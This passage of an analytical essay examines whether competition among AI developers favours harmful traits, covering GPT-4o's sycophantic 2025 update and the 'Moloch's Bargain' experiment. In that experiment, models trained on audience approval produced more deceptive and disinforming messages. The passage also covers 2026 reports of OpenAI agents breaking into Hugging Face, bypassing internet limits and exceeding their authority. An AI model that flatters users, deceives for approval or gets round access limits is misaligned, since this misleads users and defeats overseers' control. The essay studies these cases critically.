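Competition favored flattery in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought this had weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

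Before the release, a few expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. Within days, users were publicly mocking the results, and OpenAI began to restore the old version on April 28, three days after completing the release.

The episode supports both sides. User approval favored a trait that OpenAI said it did not want, as Hendrycks had predicted two years earlier. But OpenAI removed the update within a week, which is a very fast correction. It could act that quickly because the flattery was obvious enough to become a joke, and a milder version might have lasted much longer.

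Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to remove. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Hendrycks had suggested that people would defend systems they had grown fond of. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and the protests delayed its retirement from ChatGPT by about six months, to February 2026.

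A forecast of which traits competition will favor in AI systems is incomplete unless it specifies what developers are competing for. Ratings of single answers reward whatever pleases a user at that moment. Subscription revenue depends more on whether users still find the system useful months later, though it can also reward making them dependent on it. A company that buys a programming assistant can check whether the code runs, so empty praise will not keep its business for long. Benchmark scores reward correct answers to a fixed set of questions, even if the model has memorized them.

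### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience's approval is the only criterion. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories, and instructed them to stay truthful. Each model wrote competing messages on the same subject, and GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

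GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for harmful content. The table gives some of the results for the version with comments. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Win rate against original | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
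| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou examined ten combinations of model and type of harm, and harm increased in nine of them. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and less false. In one typical failure, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

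The percentage increases in the paper's abstract sound larger than these rates. Its 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama is about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method. The evidence is stronger for Qwen's social media posts, where the number with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

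The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts, such as age, education and income, instead of personal biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language again increased on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. A forecaster would therefore need to know both that the models are competing and for which audience.

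Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only read the pitches and said which would make them more likely to buy. A customer who receives a plastic case after paying for silicone may return it and buy from someone else next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalize invented claims in ways their simulated audience could not.

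Nobody corrected the models between training and testing, so the experiment resembles the first row of the flattery table. Developers do apply some corrections in practice. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, its safeguards blocked the job. The researchers found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

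### Few developers and changing rewards

Competition between AI companies selects among very few developers, far fewer than the millions of outputs that training can select among. Alchian warned that selection can only spread practices somebody has tried, and this applies strongly here, especially since leading developers copy each other. If they all use similar training methods, customers who dislike a side effect of those methods may have no alternative.

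With so few companies, a trait can also spread by accident. Suppose three of six developers make flattering systems, and one of these three grows fastest because it bought the most computing power. The covariance in the Price equation is then positive, and flattery spreads even though no customer wanted it. In Hendrycks's appendix, a trait therefore counts as an adaptation only if it helps cause its own spread. With only six companies to study, it would be hard to tell whether flattery had done so.

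What customers reward may change before selection has had much effect. If flattery alternated between a 10% advantage and an equal disadvantage every five rounds, the share of flattering systems would move between 50% and 62%, without approaching the 87% that a steady advantage would produce in 20 rounds. Winter pointed out that selection among firms depends on their behavior persisting, but developers can change a model's training objectives from one version to the next. Selection arguments should therefore work best for traits that almost every customer rewards for many years, such as low cost and speed, and less well for traits that become embarrassing once people notice them.

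### Competition and caution in 2026

Hendrycks replied to the breeding analogy by arguing that rivals leave developers little real choice. Anthropic provided evidence for this in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

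OpenAI's conduct later that year fits the argument less well. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

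On September 20, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the broader pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

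OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident. OpenAI therefore risked losing customers by delaying, which it could not have done if competition fully determined its conduct. But businesses may not want an agent that exceeds its authority, so shelving the model may also have made commercial sense. OpenAI also faced investigations by a senator and the Federal Trade Commission. Its decisions do not show how cautious it would be about a fault that was profitable, harmed only outsiders and had not become public.

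The pauses were also short compared with the changes that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, within a week of restarting its largest training run. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A few weeks' delay at one company does little to undermine that assumption, though a lasting halt across the industry would.

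Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something closer to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. This is roughly what one would predict from Hendrycks's argument, since a company can admit evaluators alone but loses ground if it slows down alone. A leading company may also gain from a general slowdown that holds back its rivals, much as firms in Schaffer's analysis can gain by hurting competitors.

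On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each company may profit by breaking it, as with an agreement between sellers to keep prices high. Outside auditors could make a breach easier to detect, but the other signatories would still have to decide how to respond.
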